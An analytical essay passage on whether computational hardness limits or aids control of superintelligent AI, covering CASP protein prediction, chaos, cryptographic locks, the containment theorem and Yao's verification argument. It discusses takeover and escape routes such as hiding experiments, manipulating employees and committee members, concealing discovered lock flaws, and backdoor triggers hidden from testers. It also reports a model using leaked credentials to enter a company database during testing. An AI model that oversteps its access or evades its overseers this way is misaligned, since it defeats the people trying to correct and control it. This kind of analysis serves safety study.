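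Researchers test structure-prediction programs in a regular contest called CASP, where teams predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet released. After the 2024 round, *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* described the folding of single protein domains (the compact units that make up larger proteins) as nearly solved. This progress came even though the general problem is NP-hard. The paper advises caution with predictions for proteins that have no known relatives, and with predictions of the effects of one or a few mutations.

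Predictions are less reliable when molecules have to fit together:

- *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* found that even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the protein complexes to high accuracy.
- *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16* reports that programs are getting better at predicting where antibodies attach to their targets, though they still missed some.
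- For 26% of the targets in the previous contest, AlphaFold 3 produced no physically possible structure in five attempts, according to *Inference-Time Projection for Physically Valid Biomolecular Diffusion Models* (2026).

Learning from examples falls short most clearly with small molecules such as drugs. On one standard benchmark, AlphaFold 3 placed 80.5% of them correctly, a figure cited in *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading programs on 2,600 structures released after the programs' training data ended. Accuracy fell steadily as the cases became less like the training examples, and the researchers concluded that the programs had largely memorised how molecules fit. A newer program trained on more than 25,000 additional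 entries did no better on unfamiliar cases.

In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) altered proteins and small molecules in ways that should, based on their chemistry, affect how they bind. The models' predictions often didn't match the expected behaviour. Someone inventing a new kind of molecular machine would mostly face unfamiliar cases, so these failures support the essay's doubts about getting one right at the first attempt. They aren't evidence of a permanent limit, since laboratories can measure more structures and programmers can build more physics into the models.

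### Choosing cases that are easy to predict

Living cells contain working molecular machines, so such machines are physically possible, and cells make them without solving Schrödinger's equation. But they evolved through trials of enormous numbers of variants over billions of years. The example therefore shows that a designer can succeed without exact calculation, though not necessarily without trials.

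A better reply is that designers don't have to predict everything. Engineers build bridges from standard beams whose behaviour they can calculate, and avoid shapes they can't analyse. Stephen Wolfram argues in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* that even systems too complex to predict in general always contain "pockets of computational reducibility", where a shortcut can predict what happens. Protein designers already use such pockets. In 2003 David Baker's group announced Top7, a small protein with a fold nobody had found in nature, and its measured structure closely matched the design. But a stable shape is much easier to design than a machine with moving parts. A designer who accepts only predictable parts may also have to give up some of the abilities that made the technology attractive.

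A few tests of each part can also make up for imperfect prediction. Suppose a device needs ten new parts, and each design has a 90% chance of working. If every part has to work the first time, the chance of success is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the designer can test each part separately and try up to three independent designs for it, the chance rises to 99%. Most of the gain comes from finding mistakes and trying again, which is the reason given in the essay for expecting a machine to need laboratories.

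### Brains and missing information

Some predictions fail because the predictor lacks information. To predict the exact band gap of a block of silicon, a physicist needs to know its temperature and which impurities it contains, even if they can solve the equation perfectly.

People are even harder to predict. In one of the essay's examples, a machine chats with an employee for a week and then has one chance to guess a password of up to ten characters. It could do much better than chance, because people choose predictable passwords. To use every clue in the conversation, however, it would have to work out how the employee would have replied under each possible password. Even a crude model of the brain, with 100 billion neurons that are each on or off, has 2 to the power of a billion possible states if just 1% of the neurons can vary. The employee's mood might also depend on a car alarm the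 night before. And if the password were the name a stranger had given the employee's childhood cat, the conversation would contain almost no information about it, so more computing wouldn't help.

Readers replied that a real intruder would look for a flaw in the software instead of guessing. One said they had guessed a password correctly the first time on two of about ten occasions, though people probably try only when they already have a good idea of what the password is. A machine could also approach a thousand employees and would need only one to be careless. Predicting a particular person perfectly is probably impossible, but a machine wouldn't need to do that to manipulate people.

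### Chaos and the limits of forecasting

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially with time, so a forecast eventually fails even if the equations are exactly right and the computer is infinitely fast. If the initial error is e, the error doubles every T days, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches E, the forecast lasts

T × log₂(E/e)

days. Suppose a forecaster knows the temperature to within 0.1 degrees, the error doubles every two days, and an error of 6.4 degrees makes the forecast useless. The error can double six times before then, so the forecast lasts 12 days. Measuring 1,000 times more precisely adds log₂ 1,000, or about ten, doubling times. The forecast now lasts 32 days, less than three times as long. Another thousandfold improvement adds only another 20 days.

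The arithmetic is the same as for the travelling salesman problem, where 1,000 times the speed let a computer handle about ten more cities, but the scarce resource here is measurement. A superintelligence would need better instruments all over the world, which take time to build and are hard to hide.

The real atmosphere is harder to predict than the example, because errors in small features such as thunderclouds grow faster than errors in large ones. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that this could put a fixed limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast. If measuring features half as large adds a day to the forecast, and each further halving adds half as much time as the one before, the total gain never reaches two days.

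Forecasters can still improve a great deal before they reach such a limit. Weather forecasts have gained about a day of useful range per decade, and by 2026 machine-learning models were making hurricane forecasts more accurate. An extra day may be enough to evacuate a city. In the temperature example, cutting the initial error by 29% gains a day, so an improvement can be useful even if it is small by the standards of complexity theory. But no such model could predict which day a hurricane will reach Miami next year.

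The limit also depends on how fast errors grow. Astronomers can predict the planets' orbits for millions of years, even though the orbits are chaotic, because the errors take so long to double. Someone who can make corrections only needs to predict as far as the next correction. People keep a broom balanced on a fingertip by watching and adjusting, though nobody can calculate how it will move over the next hour. A machine that could act repeatedly would need much less foresight than one whose plan had to run for months without correction.

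### What the need for experiments would change

In the essay, the physicist estimates a chance of more than 99% that at least one step of Yudkowsky's scenario couldn't work on the first few tries with almost no experiments. The physicist says this figure rests on guesses, several of them in fields outside the physicist's own. The conclusion is still plausible for that scenario, which needs several new technologies to work together almost immediately. It is much weaker for takeovers in general, since a machine could change its plan when a step failed. Yudkowsky's defenders say that a superintelligence would find a method critics hadn't considered. The physicist objects that people could defend any scenario that way, however absurd. That objection is fair, but ruling out one plan doesn't rule out the rest, and the physicist accepts that a takeover might be possible by other means.

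A machine that needed experiments would have to wait for cells to grow, which takes days, and for suppliers to deliver, which takes weeks, however fast it could think. It would also make mistakes, some of which it couldn't undo. It would need money, premises and equipment, any of which might attract attention. Even secret calculations could give it away, because engineers would want to know why a model was using so much computing power.

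A small risk of discovery adds up over many experiments. If each experiment independently has a 1% chance of exposing a machine's plan, 300 experiments have a 95% chance of exposing it. Even predictions that were far from perfect would reduce this risk if they let the machine run fewer experiments. With only ten, the chance of exposure would be about 10%.

All this assumes the machine has to hide its experiments from people who could stop it. If companies had already put machines in charge of laboratories and factories, experiments would be part of the machines' ordinary work, and a few harmful ones would be hard to spot among millions. Machines that controlled armed drones might not need any new technology, and a gradual loss of human influence would involve no secret project.

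Schrödinger's equation and chaos are the same on every planet, so other technological species' machines would face the same limits on prediction. These limits are a reason to doubt that a typical species loses control overnight to a machine that has only just learned physics. They are a much weaker reason to expect the species to keep control for Dick's 1,000 years, because its machines would have ample time to run experiments.

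## Whether hard problems help or hinder control of machines

If a machine needs a laboratory to carry out a dangerous plan, its makers could try to stop it by locking the equipment. Digital locks rely on hard problems, so the same difficulty that limits what machines can calculate might also help people control them. But to know whether a machine is safe to release, people have to predict what it will do, and that can be a hard problem too. Some writers use theorems about hard problems to argue that people could build a cage no machine can escape, while others use them to argue that people can't contain a superintelligence.

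### Barriers built from hard problems

Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, argues that hard problems can help us control machines. Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory, objects that warnings about superintelligence rest on a word with no technical definition, whereas hardness has an exact one. Adams concludes that anyone serious about constraining AI should build barriers out of hard problems, as cryptographers do, and that these barriers would hold however intelligent the machine was.

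A digital signature shows how such a barrier could work, though Adams doesn't describe a particular one. Suppose a DNA synthesiser makes only those sequences that a safety committee has signed. The committee computes each signature from the order and a secret key. The synthesiser can check a signature quickly, but forging one without the key means solving a problem that experts believe is intractable. If the best attack takes 2¹²⁸ steps, a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second would need about eleven trillion years. A computer 1,000 times faster would still need eleven billion, and the committee could cancel that gain by using a slightly longer key. As in the travelling salesman problem, exponential growth works against whoever wants the answer, which here is a machine trying to forge a signature.

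A lock of this kind is also a counterexample to a purely philosophical argument. Rudnick (2019) argues in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem* that people can't control a superintelligence because anyone who limits what it can do must be at least as intelligent as it. Rudnick considers the objection that a fungus can take over the muscles of ants, which are cleverer than fungi, and replies that the premise applies only to superintelligences. But a lock has no intelligence, and Rudnick would need to explain why the mathematics that stops everyone else from opening it would not stop a superintelligence.

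### Why P ≠ NP would not secure a lock

Adams illustrates hardness with NP-complete problems, such as planning the shortest tour or filling a bag with the most valuable items it can hold. If P and NP differ, every fast algorithm for such a problem fails on some inputs. Encryption requires much more than that, because nearly every randomly chosen key must be hard to find. If a fast algorithm failed on only one key in 1,000, the problem could still be intractable in the worst case, but an attacker could find the other 999 keys.

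Cryptography also requires a way to generate hard problems together with their solutions, since the legitimate user needs the solution as a key. In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described several possible worlds, all consistent with what theorists have proved. In one, P and NP differ, but cryptography fails because typical problems are easy. In another, typical problems are hard, but cryptography still fails because nobody can generate a hard problem and know its answer.

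The bag-filling problem shows how this can go wrong. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman based a cipher on a version of it that involves finding which numbers on a list add up to a given total. This version is NP-complete, but it is easy for some lists. In the list 2, 3, 7, 14, each number is larger than the sum of those before it, so anyone can break up a total of 19 by repeatedly taking the largest number that fits, first 14, then 3, then 2.

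The receiver disguises this list by multiplying each number by 17 and keeping the remainder after division by 31. The receiver then publishes the results, 3, 20, 26 and 21. A sender who picks the first, second and fourth numbers sends their total, 44. The receiver multiplies 44 by 11, which undoes the multiplication by 17, and divides by 31. The remainder is 19, which is easy to split into numbers from the original list. With 100 numbers instead of four, an eavesdropper seems to face an intractable search. But in 1982 Adi Shamir found a fast way to undo the disguise. The general problem is still NP-complete, but the cipher failed because its keys were always easy lists in disguise.

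Most cryptography relies on problems that may not be NP-hard. RSA, one of the most common systems, depends on the difficulty of splitting large numbers into their prime factors. Most theorists doubt that this is NP-hard, so a proof that P and NP differ would not guarantee that RSA is secure. Peter Shor also showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could factor such numbers quickly.

Lattice cryptography comes closer to having a proof that typical keys are hard to break. It uses a problem called learning with errors, which is to solve linear equations whose right-hand sides are all slightly wrong. School algebra would be enough without the errors, but combining the equations makes the errors grow until they swamp the answer. In 2005 Oded Regev proved that a fast method for typical cases would give a fast quantum method for the worst cases of certain lattice problems, so typical keys are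 hard to break if those worst cases are hard for quantum computers.

However, the condition is an assumption about approximations so loose that theorists don't expect finding them to be NP-hard. To keep keys short, designers also use lattices with a repeating structure, which attackers might exploit. On the cr.yp.to blog (2026), the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein criticises a 2012 paper that offered "very strong hardness guarantees" for one such system. The proof assumes that the worst cases on so-called ideal lattices are hard, and Bernstein says no expert would now recommend relying on this.

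### Getting past a lock without solving its problem

An attacker can also avoid the hard problem. A security specialist in Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* says that attackers very rarely target the cryptography itself, even when it is bad, and instead attack its implementation.

In 2006, for example, a programmer working on Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, removed code that had supplied most of the randomness for new keys. Until someone noticed in 2008, affected computers could produce only 32,767 different keys of any given type and length. An attacker could try them all instead of solving the mathematical problem, which was still as hard as before.

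A machine could also get past a control through people, without solving a hard problem. During Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5 used leaked credentials to enter a real company's database. A machine could also persuade a committee member to sign a harmful order. Even an incorruptible committee would have to understand what it was signing, because its signature would prove only that it had approved the order. If it asked the machine for designs that no human could have produced, it might not be able to tell a medicine from a poison.

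### The weaknesses that machines found in 2026

Cryptographers come to trust that a problem is hard when many skilled people have tried and failed to solve it quickly. In 2026 AI models were put to work on such problems too. HAWK, a proposed signature system meant to resist quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review when a Claude Mythos model improved the best known attack in 60 hours. According to Anthropic, this effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers usually express strength as an exponent, so halving it cuts the work of an attack by far more than half. If an attack fell from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, a computer that would have needed eleven trillion years would need 18 seconds.

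In November Anthropic published four papers on lattices. One contains a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattice problems, of the kind behind two recent US cryptographic standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, so it grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential (IT-Administrator, *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*, 2026). A review group of 21 independent cryptographers (MeriTalk, *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*) judged that the standards were safe from the algorithm in their present form. It would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest versions.

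That result weakened an assumption without breaking a system. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) urges readers to keep this distinction in mind. The result still changed expert opinion. Anthropic said in a statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), that it had less long-term confidence in structured lattices and more in unstructured ones.

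In a separate announcement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies said that the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. Both plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027. Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency had advised agencies to isolate and monitor any national security systems they couldn't fix at once, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

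These findings count against Adams's claim that such barriers constrain any intelligence. Some cryptographic schemes had always been weaker than their users believed, and it took more capable attackers to reveal this. Without the details, outsiders can't judge how much weaker the schemes are or whether anyone could break them in practice. The findings don't show that the newer standards will fail or that every hardness assumption is doubtful.

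The companies also said that systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. This is a good rule when future attackers resemble past ones, but a lock meant to hold a superintelligence has to resist an attacker more capable than any that has tested it. Developers can reduce the problem by having their best models attack each lock before they rely on it. They would then have to trust those models to report any flaws they found, and a model that wanted to escape would have a reason to hide them.

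Combining locks helps if their weaknesses are unrelated. If each of two locks has a 5% chance of failing within ten years, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in that time is 0.25%. The review group recommended such hybrids, along with designs that let engineers replace a broken lock quickly. But a very general discovery, such as a practical algorithm for all NP problems, could break both locks at once.

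### Locks that need no hard problem

Some locks would still work after that discovery, because they depend on missing information rather than on difficult calculation. Suppose the committee and the DNA synthesiser share two secret random numbers, a and b, both smaller than the prime p = 2¹²⁷ − 1. The committee writes its order as a number m, also smaller than p, and attaches a tag, the remainder when a × m + b is divided by p.

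A machine that sees one order and its tag still can't rule out any value of a. For any other order, each value of a would give a different tag, so all p tags are equally likely. The machine's chance of guessing the right tag in a single attempt is 1/p, or less than one in 10³⁸, and unlimited computing power wouldn't improve it.

This comes closest to what Adams wants, since the guarantee is a theorem and does not depend on whether P equals NP. But the committee needs a fresh pair of secret numbers for every order and has to deliver them safely. The scheme also doesn't protect against stolen secrets, faulty equipment or a committee that approves the wrong order.

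### The containment theorem

A committee would have less to worry about if a program could tell it which machines were harmful. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, prove that no program can do this for every machine. They rely on the halting problem, for which Turing proved that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually stop. Their proof goes as follows:

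1. Suppose there is a perfect checker. Given any program and its input, it always finishes, and it correctly answers whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. T only calculates, so it can't harm anyone by itself.
3. Write a new program that runs T on I and, if T ever stops, carries out a routine that is certain to harm people.
4. The new program causes harm if T stops, and causes none if T runs for ever.
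5. Give the new program to the checker. Its answer reveals whether T stops.
6. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I. Since that is impossible, there is no such checker.

For example, T might go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that there is no such number. If the new program fires a missile when T stops, it is harmless only if Goldbach was right. A perfect checker would have to settle that conjecture and every other question someone could put in this form.

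To apply the result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine could run any program on any input, and that at least one of its possible actions harms people. An ordinary laptop connected to a weapon also meets these assumptions, apart from its limited memory. So does a person. The paper itself quotes Turing's remark that someone with paper, pencil and rubber is "in effect a universal machine". The proof does not depend on the machine's intelligence, and few people would conclude from it that nobody can supervise a human worker.

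### Choosing programs that people can check

The theorem shows that every checker gets some program wrong. It doesn't follow that there is one program every checker gets wrong, or that the checker people use will be wrong about the machine they actually build. Rice's theorem, a related result, shows that no program can decide for every other program whether it will ever print the letter q, but any programmer can write one that clearly never will.

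Alfonseca and colleagues use a puzzle called the busy beaver to suggest how hard checking could be in practice. The puzzle is to find which very simple machine, starting with a blank tape and limited to a given number of internal states, writes the most symbols before it stops. No program can solve it for every number of states. When their paper appeared, the best five-state machine found so far ran for 47,176,870 steps, and researchers did not know whether about 40 others ever stopped.

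In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case, which covers nearly 17 trillion machines, with a computer-checked proof. An undecidable problem can therefore be solved for every case that someone cares about. But the difficulty grows fast, as the paper warned. One six-state machine runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps before stopping, and any modern AI system is far more complicated than a six-state machine.

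The result also depends on how the paper defines containment. A control strategy must stop the machine when there is reason to predict harm and let it act otherwise, and the second requirement makes the task impossible. A strategy that blocks every program will never let a harmful one through, and neither will one that allows only programs with a proof of safety. Requiring proof will block some harmless programs, including the missile program if Goldbach's conjecture is true, but blocking that one would be little loss.

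Engineers already design some software so that they can prove how it behaves. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a proof that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, always behaves as its specification requires. The proof was about 200,000 lines long. The researchers had designed seL4 with the proof in mind, so they didn't need a method for checking arbitrary programs.

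Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They argue that proofs work only for very restricted programs, whereas a superintelligence would have powerful sensors, take the state of the world as its input and work on problems such as epidemics and poverty. This is a serious practical objection, but the theorem does not establish it. Nobody has a mathematical definition of harm that covers medicine, politics and friendship, so there is no exact statement to prove. The theorem needs no such definition because it assumes a routine that harms people.

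Capable machines might help with the purely mathematical part of the problem. People could require an untrusted machine to prove that its design has some property, then check the proof with a simple program. They would still have to make sure that the statement proved was the one they cared about. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Stefan Szeider made the same point after OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

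The paper's conclusion is milder than its title. In a paragraph missing from the version they circulated in 2016, Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods could make the rate of mistakes arbitrarily small, though never zero. A one-in-a-million chance of a fatal mistake each year would add up to only about 1% over 10,000 years.

### Whether verifying alignment is intractable

Every real computer has finite memory, which removes the undecidability in principle. A computer with n bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states, so if it receives no new input, it must either stop or repeat itself within 2ⁿ steps. But even a few hundred bits allow far too many states to examine one by one, so for real machines the question is whether checking their behaviour is intractable.

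Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that it is, on four assumptions:

- The machine's design is flexible enough to produce any pattern of safe and unsafe behaviour.
- A machine counts as safe only if someone has proved that it won't cause a catastrophe on any possible input.
- A higher error rate never means a lower risk of catastrophe.
- As machines become more powerful, society tolerates less risk, so the acceptable error rate approaches zero.

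The main complexity result again uses a panel of m on/off switches, and a logical formula that is true or false for each setting. Yao imagines a machine that reads a setting and acts safely if the formula is true and dangerously if it is false. The machine is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2ᵐ settings. Deciding this is one of the hardest problems in coNP, the mirror image of NP, in which "no" answers are quick to check. Here, a single setting that makes the formula false confirms a "no". A fast method for verifying every such machine would therefore prove that P equals NP.

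Yao extends the result to machines that may make a few errors. If the formula is false anywhere, the machine fails on at least one of the 2ᵐ settings, so allowing an error rate below 2⁻ᵐ doesn't make the problem easier. Yao says that a standard of one failure in a billion, which high-stakes uses might demand, is in the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system.

But for a standard of one error in a billion, random testing works however many switches there are. If a machine fails on at least one input in a billion, three billion random tests have a 95% chance of catching it. With 30 switches, the proof covers error rates below 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion, but a computer can test all billion settings in seconds. With 100 switches, testing every setting is infeasible, but the proof then covers only error rates below about 10⁻³⁰.

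Yao gives the good answer that a misaligned machine or a hostile user won't choose inputs at random. Suppose a machine behaves well until it receives a 128-bit password. Random tests would practically never find the password, but anyone who knew it could trigger the dangerous behaviour at will. Yao describes a version in which finding that behaviour is as hard as breaking a cipher. The cryptography that Adams would use to confine a machine could then hide its dangerous behaviour from the people confining it.

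But an attacker who doesn't know the password faces the same search as the people testing the machine. In Yao's construction, finding a dangerous input means finding a setting that makes the formula false, which is NP-hard. If the search is too hard for the testers, it is also too hard for an attacker with similar resources and no inside knowledge. The attacker still has one advantage, because a single dangerous input is enough for an attack, while the testers have to rule out every one.

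Designers can also avoid verifying the hard part of a system. For example, an enormous neural network could control an insulin pump while a small separate program caps the dose. An engineer could then prove that the pump never exceeds the cap by examining only the small program. The cap wouldn't protect a patient from receiving too little insulin, and nobody knows how to write a similar program to enforce a rule such as "don't manipulate people".

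Some neural networks are small enough to verify directly. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking properties of a common type of network is NP-complete, then checked several properties of networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had 300 artificial neurons. Worst-case hardness therefore needn't prevent verification, but today's methods may not scale to leading language models, which are far larger.

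Yao adds several results from outside complexity theory, and at least one of the proofs fails. That proof is meant to show that robustly safe networks occupy zero volume in the space of possible networks, so that training would almost never find one. Yao measures safety by a margin that changes continuously with the network's settings. If the required margin is 0.1 and a network's margin is 0.2, any small enough change to its settings keeps the margin above 0.1. The safe networks around it therefore occupy more than zero volume.

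Another result is that safe behaviours are a vanishingly small share of all possible behaviours, but it assumes that only one behaviour is safe. Even a tiny share would be weak evidence that machines can't be controlled, because designers don't choose behaviours at random. Similarly, people can write readable sentences even though almost all random strings of letters are unreadable.

### What impossibility results leave open

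*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts dozens of impossibility results into five groups by what makes the task impossible. Deduction covers the limits of proof and computation, including undecidability. Induction covers the limits of learning from finite experience. Indistinguishability applies when different causes produce the same data. Trade-offs apply when nobody can satisfy several aims at once. Intractability applies when a task needs more time or memory than is available.

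The theorem about containing superintelligence belongs to the first group, where the survey lists "uncontainability" as proved. Yao's result about verification appeared later and would belong to the last group. The survey lists the claim that AI is uncontrollable as proved only loosely and "under degenerate conditions", and it lists the claim that nobody can reliably interrupt a machine as still open.

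Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that the results about deduction rule out 100% guarantees of security. That is a fair reading, but the lack of a guarantee is compatible with a risk of 99% or of one in a billion, so Yampolskiy's near-certainty of doom needs other support. Engineers cannot absolutely guarantee that bridges or aircraft are safe either, but they can learn from failures, which would be impossible after extinction.

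### The same objection to both sides

Adams asks people who favour drastic restrictions on AI for arguments as rigorous as complexity theory. Alfonseca and colleagues do offer theorems, as does Yao, but critics can give them the same answer they give Adams, that a theorem about the worst case implies little about a case that someone has chosen.

| Argument | What the mathematics covers | What the conclusion needs |
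|---|---|---|
| Hard problems can confine any machine (Adams) | If P ≠ NP, every fast algorithm fails on some inputs | Machines fail on nearly every lock that people make |
| Nobody can contain a superintelligence (Alfonseca and colleagues) | Every checker is wrong about some program | Every checker is wrong about the machine that people build |
| Verifying alignment is intractable (Yao) | If P ≠ NP, no fast checker is right about every flexible machine | No fast check works for the machine that people choose |

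It would be inconsistent to dismiss Adams's barriers because real locks may be easy cases but treat the containment theorem as proof that real machines are hard cases, or to dismiss the theorem because real machines may be easy cases but accept the barriers.

Whether hard problems help or hinder control depends largely on who chooses the case to be solved. Cryptographers choose their own keys, so they can look for problems that are hard on average. Engineers who write a program themselves can keep it simple enough to check, but those who train a neural network choose the training method and the data but not the resulting program. If machines designed their own successors, the choice could pass to them, and a machine could hide something by picking a design that was hard to check. People could still refuse any design that came without a proof, as long as they had the power to refuse and were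 willing to do without the designs they rejected.

One technological species might insist on machines it can check, while another might build whatever works best. Undecidability would limit both, but it wouldn't determine which of them kept control.
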